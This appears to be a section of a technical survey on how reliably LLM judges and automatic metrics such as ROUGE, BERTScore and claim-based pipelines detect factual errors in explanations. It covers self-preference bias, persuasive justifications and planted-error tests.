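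Judges may also reward detail that is wrong. In *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026), vision-language models compared pairs of answers about images. The judges chose correctly in more than 65 percent of pairs when the more informative answer was wrong in 32 percent of them. When the researchers raised that share to half, the judges did only slightly better than chance.

### The judge's own style

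Ansari and colleagues tested whether judges favour their own writing by comparing the rank each judge gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven judges gave the same answer. This keeps answer quality constant. All eight judges ranked their own answers higher than the others did, by 1.22 places on average. The gap was smallest for Qwen 3.8 27B, at 0.32 places, and largest for GPT-5.6 Sol, at 2.94. Sol ranked its own answers at about 1.7, while the other judges ranked them at about 4.7 on average.

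The judges didn't know which model had written which answer. Telling them weakened their preference for their own answers by only 0.09 places, so hiding the names doesn't solve the problem. Ansari and colleagues suggest that judges respond to familiar style, formatting or habits of reasoning. A judge may also apply the same standard for a good medical answer when it writes and when it judges, in which case it would favour its own answers without any bias towards style. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, but both have the same effect on a comparison between writers.

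Some judges also favour other models from the same developer. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) had large models judge smaller models' feedback on stories, including feedback from a model in each judge's own family. The Gemma and Llama judges chose their own family's feedback 3.8 and 2.6 percentage points more often than the other judges did, but the Qwen judge chose its own family's feedback 2.8 points less often.

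In a comparison between people and models, these preferences work against people, because no judge in the panel writes like them.

### One quality colouring another

Judges often let a good impression of one quality raise their scores for others, as human raters do. Psychologists call this the halo effect.

Sunkavalli measured the effect in essay scoring. Good essays tend to be good in several ways, so he first removed the part of each score that the essay's overall standard and the judge's strictness could explain. He then correlated the remaining scores for different qualities. For six cheaper judges, the median correlation was 0.31 when the judge scored all the qualities in one response and 0.16 when it scored each one separately.

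His comparison with trained human raters gave conflicting results. The first analysis, which used different essays for people and models, suggested a stronger halo effect in the models. A later one, which used the same essays for both, found no credible evidence of this. Separate scoring is still an easy improvement, and *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) uses it as its main way to avoid the halo effect. But it doesn't add knowledge, so a judge that hasn't learned where water is densest will still miss M's second error.

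### Fourteen judges and a plausible explanation

*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether adding an explanation changes a judge's verdict on the same answer. Its benchmark, JUPE, contains questions about medical images, charts and pictures that often lead models into errors. The main set has 180 answers from GPT-5.4 mini, 96 wrong and 84 right. The same model wrote a justification of 80 to 100 words for each answer.

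Fourteen judges saw the image, the question and the answer, with or without the justification. They labelled each answer definitely incorrect, probably incorrect, probably correct or definitely correct. The researchers counted the first two labels as rejection and the last two as acceptance.

| Average of 14 judges | Answer alone | With a justification |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected | 42.4% | 29.7% |
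| Right answers rejected | 23.3% | 12.6% |

With the justification, a judge rejected about 12 fewer of the 96 wrong answers on average, but accepted about nine more of the 84 right ones. The two changes nearly cancelled out, so overall accuracy fell by less than two percentage points, from about 58 to about 57 percent. Accuracy alone therefore barely reflects how much worse the judges became at catching errors.

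Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions under uncertainty, separates two possible causes. *Discriminability*, d′, measures how well a judge tells wrong answers from right ones. The *criterion*, c, measures how readily it rejects answers of either kind. If W is the share of wrong answers that a judge rejects and R the share of right answers that it rejects, then:

d′ = z(W) − z(R)

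c = [z(W) + z(R)] / 2

The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. It is 0 for a share of one half and negative for smaller shares. A d′ of 0 means that a judge rejects right and wrong answers equally often, and a lower c means that it accepts answers more readily. For the average rejection rates without a justification:

d′ = −0.192 − (−0.729) = 0.54

c = (−0.192 − 0.729) / 2 = −0.46

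With a justification:

d′ = −0.533 − (−1.146) = 0.61

c = (−0.533 − 1.146) / 2 = −0.84

The justifications mainly made judges more willing to accept an answer and hardly changed discriminability. Cai and colleagues calculated the criterion (c) and discriminability (d′) for each judge, then averaged the changes. The criterion fell by 0.39 (95 percent confidence interval 0.29 to 0.50). The average change in d′ was +0.04 (−0.16 to +0.26), so discriminability could have improved or worsened somewhat.

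Two control experiments suggest that the shift happened because the explanations supported the particular answer being judged. A vague text that could accompany any answer made the judges slightly stricter. An explanation taken from a different question made all 14 judges much stricter about both right and wrong answers.

Two judges didn't become more lenient when answers came with justifications. Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected 61.5 percent of the wrong answers without a justification and 67.7 percent with one. The vague text shifted its criterion by almost the same amount, so its verdicts seem to have depended little on what the justifications said. GPT-5.6 Luna's rejection rate for wrong answers rose from 28.1 to 38.5 percent, and it became better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Its resistance didn't hold on a separate set of pictures, where it accepted more wrong answers when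 they came with explanations.

The size of the effect may not carry over to explanations of text. The judges also ran at the lowest reasoning setting their developers allowed, and more time to reason might have helped them.

### When the judge sees the reasoning

Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) ran a similar test with text alone in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*. A small model, Qwen3-8B, correctly answered 23.2 percent of 500 factual questions. Judges saw either its answer alone or the answer with the reasoning that led to it. They had to reply "certain" if they were sure the answer was correct and "uncertain" otherwise, and the researchers counted "certain" as acceptance.

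The table gives percentages of all 500 answers, first without the reasoning and then with it. (The paper defines the figures for wrong acceptances and wrong rejections differently, but they only add up as shares of all answers.)

| Judge | Accepted | Wrong but accepted | Right but rejected | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 57.8 → 88.0 | 38.2 → 65.8 | 3.6 → 1.0 | 58.2 → 33.2 |
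| GPT-4o | 44.0 → 41.2 | 23.4 → 22.0 | 2.6 → 4.0 | 74.0 → 74.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 55.8 → 35.4 | 34.6 → 18.0 | 2.0 → 5.8 | 63.4 → 76.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 43.0 → 18.8 | 22.0 → 5.8 | 2.2 → 10.2 | 75.8 → 84.0 |

Qwen3-8B was judging its own answers, but that doesn't explain its leniency, because the acceptance rate of Llama 3.1 8B, a model from another developer, rose from 79.8 to 93.2 percent.

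Tu and colleagues attribute the stronger judges' gains to their ability to find mistakes in the reasoning. For example, when asked who the girl in Green Day's video for "21 Guns" was, Qwen3-8B first placed the song on the wrong album in its reasoning, then gave a wrong name. A judge that can detect the album error can use it as evidence against the answer, even if it can't identify the girl.

The figures support only part of this explanation. Claude also rejected 44 percent of the right answers with the reasoning, compared with 9 percent without it. By the same formulas as before, its d′ fell from 1.88 to 1.59, while c rose from −0.37 to 0.64. Claude had become much stricter, which improves accuracy when three quarters of the answers are wrong. Nothing suggests that it had become better at telling right answers from wrong ones, although with only 116 right answers, the fall in d′ may be due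 to chance. Qwen3-8B, the weak judge, became more lenient and probably less discerning, as its d′ fell from 1.02 to 0.65.

An easy set of questions can hide a judge's tendency to accept almost every answer. On school mathematics problems, Qwen3-8B's accuracy as a judge rose from 75.2 to 94.6 percent when it was given the reasoning behind each answer. But 94 percent of the answers were right, and the model accepted 99 percent of all answers. On a harder set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, adding the reasoning lowered its accuracy from 67.9 to 57.9 percent.

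Reasoning written by a stronger model misled strong judges. DeepSeek-V3.1 answered 46.4 percent of the factual questions correctly. Claude wrongly accepted 6.2 percent of all the answers when it didn't see DeepSeek's reasoning, and 33.8 percent when it did. Claude's accuracy fell from 90.0 to 55.8 percent, and GPT-4o's from 88.0 to 51.6 percent. Tu and colleagues suspect that DeepSeek's reasoning is plausible and well structured even when it leads to a wrong answer. The judges had rejected most of these wrong answers before seeing the reasoning, so a lack of knowledge can't be the main cause.

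In a further experiment, the researchers inserted four true but irrelevant sentences, such as one about the Earth's orbit, at the start of Qwen3-8B's reasoning. GPT-4o's acceptance rate fell from 48.6 to 18.4 percent. Since 44.8 percent of the answers in this set were right, GPT-4o must have rejected many right answers because the text around them was incoherent. Putting the same sentences at the end of the reasoning lowered the rate only to 39.2 percent. The added sentences are all fluent but interrupt the reasoning, so the experiment tests coherence, although Tu and colleagues call it a test of fluency.

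### Which remedies help

**A reference text** gives the judge something to compare an explanation with, so the judge relies less on how plausible the explanation sounds. This comparison has the same limits as any check against a source, and it doesn't remove a judge's preference for its own writing. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), models judging texts about images favoured their own output with or without a reference.

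Neither Cai and colleagues nor Tu and colleagues let their judges search for evidence. The claim-by-claim checkers described earlier do search, but their verdicts are only as reliable as the evidence they find. Search would probably help most with claims like M's about 0 °C, which one reliable page can settle.

Cai and colleagues gave ten judges answers with explanations written to persuade, and told them to work out their own answer before judging. This instruction raised the rate at which they rejected wrong answers by 13 percent, and telling them to be conservative raised it by 25 percent. If these are relative increases, as the paper's wording suggests, they amount to about four and seven percentage points, which isn't enough to undo the effect of the explanations. The results varied by judge, and one rejected slightly fewer wrong answers when told to be conservative.

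This was a weak test of solving first because the judges could output only a verdict, not a written solution. Still, knowing the right answer doesn't always stop a judge from accepting a wrong one. The 14 judges answered 93 percent of a set of easy questions correctly themselves, but persuasive explanations reduced the share of wrong answers they rejected from 84 to 77 percent.

A judge could also grade a short answer before it sees the explanation, so that the explanation can't influence the verdict. This doesn't help when the explanation itself needs grading. For text M, someone would have to separate the claims first and have the judge check each one alone.

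Excluding a model's judgments of its own output, as Liu and colleagues did in their study of summaries, removes the most direct form of self-preference and has no drawback if other judges are available. It does not remove any preference for models from the same family, which *Who Judges Matters* (2026) examines with judges that never score their own output. It also does not remove any preference that all the judges share for the way models write.

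Ansari and colleagues recommend panels of judges from different model families, though they didn't test whether panels agree better with physicians than single judges do. A panel reduces the effect of self-preference, because if one of eight judges favors its own answer by 1.22 places, that answer's average rank moves by only 0.15 places. But averaging can't remove an error that most judges share, and in JUPE, 12 of the 14 judges became more lenient when they saw a justification.

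Asking one judge repeatedly helps even less. Norman and colleagues found two judges that gave nearly the same verdicts each time but strongly favoured answers in a particular position. Sunkavalli found that averaging repeated scores made them more stable but not more accurate.

Sunkavalli used 100 essays with human scores to correct each judge's average strictness. On other essays, the typical error fell from 191 to 160 points out of 1,000. Most of the error remained because the judges also ranked the essays differently from people, and adding the same number of points to every score doesn't change the ranking.

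## Which automatic scores fall when a true explanation is made false?

Text H, the human-written explanation of why ice floats, becomes false if someone replaces "hydrogen" with "covalent". Its grammar, length, order and style stay the same. In a planted-error test, researchers change correct texts in this way, score both versions and check whether the false one scores lower.

Scoring an explanation before and after making it false separates fluency from truth better than comparing scores with human ratings of ordinary texts. Good writers and strong models tend to produce texts that are both more fluent and more accurate, so a score that measured only fluency could still correlate with ratings of factuality. When only a fact changes, fluency can't explain a difference between the scores. A good test also includes changes that keep the explanation true, such as paraphrases, because a score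 that fell after every change would otherwise pass.

### ROUGE and BERTScore

*ROUGE* (2004) introduced a family of scores that count the words, or sequences of words, that a text shares with texts written by people. The simplest is:

ROUGE-1 = words of the reference text that the scored text also contains / all words of the reference text

ROUGE-2 does the same for pairs of neighbouring words. ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that occur in both texts in the same order, even with other words in between.

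With the original H as the reference text, the false version has 29 of its 30 words, so its ROUGE-1 is 0.97. The change breaks two of the 28 word pairs within H's sentences, for a ROUGE-2 of 0.93. A true paraphrase does far worse:

> Ice is less dense than liquid water. Weak links between its molecules hold them farther apart in an open framework, so a kilogram of ice takes up roughly one eleventh more space.

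It shares only eight of H's 30 words, so its ROUGE-1 is 0.27.

ROUGE-1 also ignores word order, so it can miss a reversal of cause and effect. "Ice floats because it is less dense" and "Ice is less dense because it floats" contain the same seven words, so their ROUGE-1 is 1. Their ROUGE-2 is 0.5.

BERTScore is meant to recognise paraphrases. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, give the example of the reference "people like foreign cars". Two older word-matching scores rate "people like visiting places abroad" above "consumers prefer imported cars". BERTScore instead represents each word, or part of a word, by an embedding that depends on the words around it, and compares the embeddings:

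1. For each word of the reference, a program finds the most similar word in the scored text. The average of these similarities is the recall, R.
2. It does the same for each word of the scored text. This average is the precision, P.
3. The final score is 2PR/(P + R).

Suppose the best match for "hydrogen" in the false version of H has a similarity of 0.8 and the other 29 words match perfectly. The recall is then (29 + 0.8)/30, or 0.99. With a similarity of 0, it would still be 0.97. The real figure would differ slightly because changing one word also changes the embeddings of its neighbours. An optional version gives more weight to rare words such as "hydrogen", but most of the score would still come from the unchanged words.

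BERTScores are also hard to interpret because even unrelated sentences score fairly high. Zhang and colleagues therefore suggest rescaling them as (score − b)/(1 − b), where b is the average score of random sentence pairs. If b were 0.80, a score of 0.90 would become 0.50.

### Scores that rise as errors are added

In *GO FIGURE*, Gabriel, Celikyilmaz and colleagues (2020) planted one, two or three errors in human-written summaries and scored each version against the source document. They used 500 summaries from each of three collections. The table shows average scores, out of 100, for one-sentence summaries of BBC news. It separates errors in names and other entities from other errors, such as an added "not" or an adjective with the opposite meaning. FEQA is a question-answering method similar to QAGS.

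| Score | Type of error | Correct summary | 1 error | 2 errors | 3 errors | Random summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | Entities | 10.61 | 10.49 | 10.40 | 10.33 | 5.44 |
| ROUGE-1 | Other | 10.61 | 10.76 | 10.86 | 10.92 | 5.44 |
| BERTScore | Entities | 83.76 | 83.53 | 83.36 | 83.21 | 80.08 |
| BERTScore | Other | 83.76 | 83.56 | 83.38 | 83.26 | 80.08 |
| FEQA | Entities | 27.87 | 23.20 | 20.05 | 15.81 | 1.18 |
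| FEQA | Other | 27.87 | 26.94 | 26.55 | 26.06 | 1.18 |

ROUGE-1 rose with each error that did not involve an entity, perhaps because inserted words such as "not" are common in news articles. ROUGE-L rose too. Both scores also rose very slightly on longer news summaries but fell, as they should, on summaries of conversations.

BERTScore always fell, but three errors lowered it by only about 15 percent of the gap between its scores for a correct summary and a random one. A drop that small shows up in an average over 500 texts but would be hard to notice in a single explanation. FEQA fell by 45 percent of its own gap when the errors involved entities and by only 7 percent when they didn't. This fits the earlier point that questions about nouns can miss a false causal claim.

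A score that passes this test may still miss the errors models make on their own. Gabriel and colleagues also marked the errors in 250 model-generated summaries from each of two collections. The correlation between BERTScore and the number of errors was −0.17 for the BBC summaries, which is weak but in the right direction, and 0.03 for the conversations. For FEQA, the correlations were 0.04 and −0.03, respectively.

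### High similarity, few supported statements

In *On the Factual Consistency of Text-based Explainable Recommendation Models*, Kabongo and Guigue (2025) compared explanations' similarity to a reference text with their accuracy, but did not deliberately add errors. Six recommendation models generated explanations of why a shopper would like or dislike an Amazon product. A language model extracted the opinions from the shopper's review, and a program joined them into the reference text. For a sweater, the reference was that the shopper would appreciate its cute design but might dislike the cheap material.

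BERTScores ranged from 0.81 to 0.90, but when a language model checked the individual statements, the reference supported an average of only 4 to 33 percent of them, depending on the recommendation model and product category. A generated text could praise the sweater's material in almost the same words and still have a high BERTScore.

The study's design explains part of the gap. The program built every reference from similar phrases, such as "The user would appreciate this product because", so an explanation that repeats them gets a higher similarity score whatever follows. The recommendation models also had to predict a shopper's opinions, which is harder than explaining a known fact. The percentage measures source consistency, so a low one means that the shopper's review didn't support the statements.

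XRec, the only one of the six models based on a large language model, had some of the lowest similarity scores but the highest share of supported statements in four of the five product categories. Choosing a model by similarity would therefore have meant rejecting the one that did best on the statement check. But when Kabongo and Guigue used an entailment model for the check, XRec came last in the same four categories. Most statements lacked support under both versions of the check.

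### Five versions of 100 answers

Most planted-error tests ask only whether a score falls. At EURECOM, a French research institute, Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust the Judges?*, tested whether scores keep falling as errors accumulate. They took 100 questions that people had typed into Google, with answers of 250 to 700 characters, mostly from Wikipedia, and produced five versions of each answer:

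1. A language model paraphrased the correct answer. This is version A0.
2. A program marked phrases likely to contain facts, such as dates and places, and left out those that shared words with the question.
3. A language model ranked the phrases by importance, and the program kept the top portion, for example 80 percent.
4. The program divided these into four groups, each with a mix of more and less important phrases.
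5. A language model replaced one group at a time with plausible but wrong alternatives, which gave versions A1 to A4. Each version keeps the errors of the one before.

In an answer about American independence, A1 changes the date of the Declaration from July 4 to August 5, 1776. A2 also changes the year to 1781, A3 changes the federal holiday to an "unofficial event", and A4 replaces British rule of the colonies with Spanish rule.

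The researchers tested two kinds of method, both of which compared each version with the original answer. LLM judges read the whole text and gave it a whole-number score from 1 to 5. Claim-based pipelines split the texts into claims, checked each one and calculated a score from the results. One pipeline used GPT-4o-mini and came from RAGAS, a toolkit for evaluating systems that answer questions from retrieved documents. The other two used an open model to split the texts and a small entailment model to check the claims.

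In the table, a correlation of −1 would mean the score fell consistently as the error level rose. Kendall's tau depends only on whether the score put the versions in the right order.

| Method | Model | Correlation with error level | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGAS pipeline | GPT-4o-mini | −0.87 | −0.95 |
| Pipeline with entailment model | Llama 3.3 70B | −0.83 | −0.94 |
| Pipeline with entailment model | Gemma 3 12B | −0.82 | −0.96 |
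| LLM judge | Llama 3.3 70B | −0.74 | −0.86 |
| LLM judge | Phi-4 14B | −0.74 | −0.81 |
| LLM judge | Mistral Small 3.1 24B | −0.71 | −0.76 |
| LLM judge | Gemma 3 4B | −0.63 | −0.79 |
| LLM judge | Qwen2.5 7B | −0.63 | −0.72 |
| LLM judge | Prometheus 2 7B | −0.62 | −0.70 |

All three pipelines did better than all six judges. The average RAGAS score fell from 1 to about 0.2, close to the share of facts the researchers left unchanged in A4. Prometheus 2 did worst, although its developers trained it specifically to grade text.

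The judges' coarse scale explains little of the gap. A judge following the grading instructions might reasonably give the five versions 5, 3, 2, 2 and 1, which would correlate at −0.94 with the error level. The judges' correlations were weaker because their scores did not fall consistently as the error level rose.

The choice of models is a more serious limitation. The judges were open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, and the experiments first appeared in a 2025 workshop paper, so they can't show how well the strongest judges of 2026 would do. Llama 3.3 70B was tested in both kinds of method and did better in a pipeline, but there the entailment model checked the claims, so both the method and the model doing the checking had changed.

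The test errors also have weaknesses. In an answer about who breaks a tie in the US Senate, A1 gives the wrong article of the Constitution but still correctly names the vice president. The pipelines count such a detail as heavily as the answer itself, the same weakness the VITAL study found in FActScore. In an answer about a song, A1 changes the composer from Stephen Foster to Henry Bishop in one sentence but still names Foster in the next, so a judge could detect the error without the reference.

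Gharsallah and colleagues compared their model-written errors with those of a human expert. Two evaluators judged 80 pairs of altered answers without knowing who had written which, and 82.5 percent of the pairs ended without a clear preference. But the evaluators' individual choices hardly agreed beyond chance (kappa = 0.11), so the result is only weak support for using model-written errors.

### Does splitting into claims help?

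A second study from 2026, *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (Zhang, 2026), separates splitting from the other parts of a pipeline. Zhang gave the same model the same question, answer and reference text in a single prompt, and changed only what the model had to split. The model then labelled the answer supported, partially supported or unsupported. Zhang tested all four designs on three models (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-4.1 and Gemini Flash Lite).

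Each of three collections supplied 400 answers, half of them exact copies of the reference. In TruthfulQA, the other half were common misconceptions. In ASQA and QAMPARI, the other half contained only half the required content, so the correct label was "partially supported". The table shows the percentage of correct labels, from the worst to the best of the three judges.

| What the judge split into claims | TruthfulQA: misconceptions | ASQA: missing content | QAMPARI: missing list items |
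|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93.0–97.0 | 69.8–85.0 | 99.3–99.8 |
| The answer | 96.3–97.8 | 55.0–77.8 | 92.8–97.5 |
| The reference | 95.5–98.5 | 86.8–97.5 | 99.5–99.8 |
| Both | 96.8–98.0 | 75.5–90.0 | 98.3–99.3 |

Splitting the answer into claims made judges slightly better at detecting false statements. The gain over an undivided judgment was 0.5 to 3.3 percentage points and was statistically significant for two of the four judges, which include Claude Sonnet 4.6, although it was tested with only the first two designs. But splitting the answer made the judges worse at noticing omissions, because a list of the claims in an answer doesn't show what is missing. GPT-4.1 recognised 16 percent of the incomplete ASQA answers when it split the answer and 87 percent when it split the reference. In a smaller check, telling the judge to consider completeness did not close the gap between splitting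 the answer and splitting nothing.

Splitting both texts used the most tokens and was less accurate on ASQA than splitting only the reference. On ASQA, splitting only the reference used 28 to 29 percent more tokens than judging the texts whole, and splitting both used 71 to 74 percent more.

Splitting alone is therefore unlikely to explain the pipelines' lead in the EURECOM study. Those pipelines also checked each claim separately and calculated the score from the results, while Zhang's judges did everything in one response and chose the final label themselves. The separate check or the calculation may matter more, but neither study tested them individually. The studies' tasks also differ, since ordering five versions is harder than telling a misconception from an exact copy of the right answer.

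The best design also depends on whether an omission counts as an error. When Zhang relabelled 60 answers by hand, nine incomplete ASQA answers became "supported" because everything in them was correct. Under the new labels, all three judges did best when splitting the answer and worst when splitting the reference, although the top designs were only one or two answers apart. In another test, models answered 50 ASQA questions. Judges that split the reference accepted only 16 to 38 percent of the full answers, perhaps because many answers left out some of the reference's content. Such a judge could be too strict with a good explanation that makes different points from the reference.

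### Judges with and without a reference

The judges in both studies had a correct answer to compare with. An earlier test, FBI, shows how much this can matter. Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues collected 2,400 altered answers in 22 categories for *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists* (2024). GPT-4 Turbo wrote the original answers and most of the alterations, and people checked every alteration. The factual errors included wrong names and numbers, reversed statements and missing facts.

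When GPT-4 Turbo judged each answer alone and had to give reasons, 54 percent of the factual errors did not change its score. Adding detailed grading rules raised this to 73 percent. When it chose between the original and altered answers, it failed to choose the original in 42 to 63 percent of cases, depending on the instructions. With the original as a reference, it gave full marks to only 11 percent of the answers with factual errors. Without a reference, it sometimes mentioned the error in its reasons but did not lower the score, so the reasons could reveal a little more than the score.

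Harmless changes, which should not affect the score, show how strict a judge is. GPT-4 Turbo with a reference gave full marks to only 63 percent of answers with such changes. Llama 3 70B gave full marks to 1 percent of answers with factual errors, but also to only 13 percent of those with harmless changes, so it caught almost every error by marking down almost everything. As with the JUPE benchmark, the share of errors caught doesn't show how well a judge tells true from false.

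These judges are old, and the figures are mainly of historical interest. The 2026 judges in Zhang's study labelled at least 93 percent of the TruthfulQA answers correctly when they had a reference. Accuracy on a small sample fell to between 55 and 75 percent when they didn't. Part of that drop may be due to the task, because a judge can't determine whether a reference supports an answer without one.

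### Adding sentences to fact-checking explanations

An addition can also make an explanation false. Marinov (2025) tested four scores on explanations of fact-checkers' verdicts in a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Evaluating Faithfulness of LLM Generated Explanations for Claims*. A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, wrote explanations for 350 claims from PolitiFact, based on the evidence in the journalists' reports. The scores were FactCC, UniEval, and versions of QAGS and G-Eval, and all four compared an explanation with the evidence. UniEval uses a model trained to answer yes-or-no questions about a text's quality, and the version of G-Eval used the same Llama model as judge.

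Marinov then added one to three sentences to the end of the model's explanations, either true sentences unrelated to the claim or related sentences that the evidence didn't support. With three unrelated sentences, FactCC and UniEval scores fell by 0.2 to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, G-Eval fell by less than 0.1, and QAGS hardly changed. With three related but unsupported sentences, one score fell by 0.08 and the other three rose slightly.

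The related sentences are the more realistic test, because a model that invents evidence usually stays on the subject. They also share vocabulary with the evidence, which probably explains why the scores hardly changed. For text M, the model-generated explanation of why ice floats, an unrelated sentence might be about the US Senate, while a related one might say that ice from salt water has a different kind of lattice. A score that detects only unrelated sentences measures relevance more than source consistency.

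The four scores were also almost uncorrelated with each other (−0.12 to 0.09), so a different score would have ranked the explanations differently. Average G-Eval scores were slightly higher for explanations of wrong verdicts (4.88 out of 5) than for explanations of right ones (4.75). An explanation can follow its evidence and still reach the wrong verdict, but that is a poor reason to score it higher.

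UniEval and G-Eval tended to rate the model's explanations above the journalists' own. This could reflect a preference for model-like wording, especially as G-Eval's judge was the same model that wrote the explanations. Journalists may also have used knowledge that was missing from the evidence. The thesis can't separate these causes, because nobody labelled which statements the evidence supported. Its versions of the four scores also used small models and some changed procedures, so the results are weak evidence about the best current checkers.

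### Which method detects which error

The table combines these results with those for the methods described earlier. "Yes" means the score usually falls when the text has the fault. The entries for repetition are mostly inferred from how each score is calculated, because few of the tests used texts with repetition deliberately added. The column "Unsupported but true" covers true statements missing from the source or reference text. A score meant to measure consistency with the source should fall for these statements, but a score meant to measure factuality should not.

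| Method | Wrong detail | Wrong central fact | Omission | Repetition | Unsupported but true | Input needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 (recall) | Barely; can rise | Barely; can rise | Yes | No | No | Reference text | Almost none |
| BERTScore | Slightly | Slightly | Yes | Slightly, if at all | Slightly | Reference text | Very low |
| Entailment model | Often | Often | No | No | Often, less so if the wording is close | Source | About $0.02 per 1,000 claims for MiniCheck in 2024 |
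| Questions put to both texts | If a question asks about it | If a question asks about it | No | No | Sometimes | Source | Low to moderate; several model runs per text |
| Claim-by-claim check with search | Often | Often, but no more than for a detail | Only if the score includes recall | No; can rise | Only if the search finds no evidence | Search engine or encyclopedia | High; up to 13 calls per claim for SAFE |
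| Claim-based comparison with a reference | Yes | Yes, but no more than for a detail | Yes | No | Yes | Reference text | Moderate; low with open models |
| List of key points | Only if it is on the list | Yes | Yes | No | No | List of points | An hour or more of human work per question, then low |
| LLM judge alone | Often not | Often not | Sometimes | Unreliable | Depends on what the model knows | Nothing | One call |
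| LLM judge with a reference | Usually | Usually | Best if it splits the reference | Only if asked, and unreliable | Sometimes | Reference text | One call, with more text to read |
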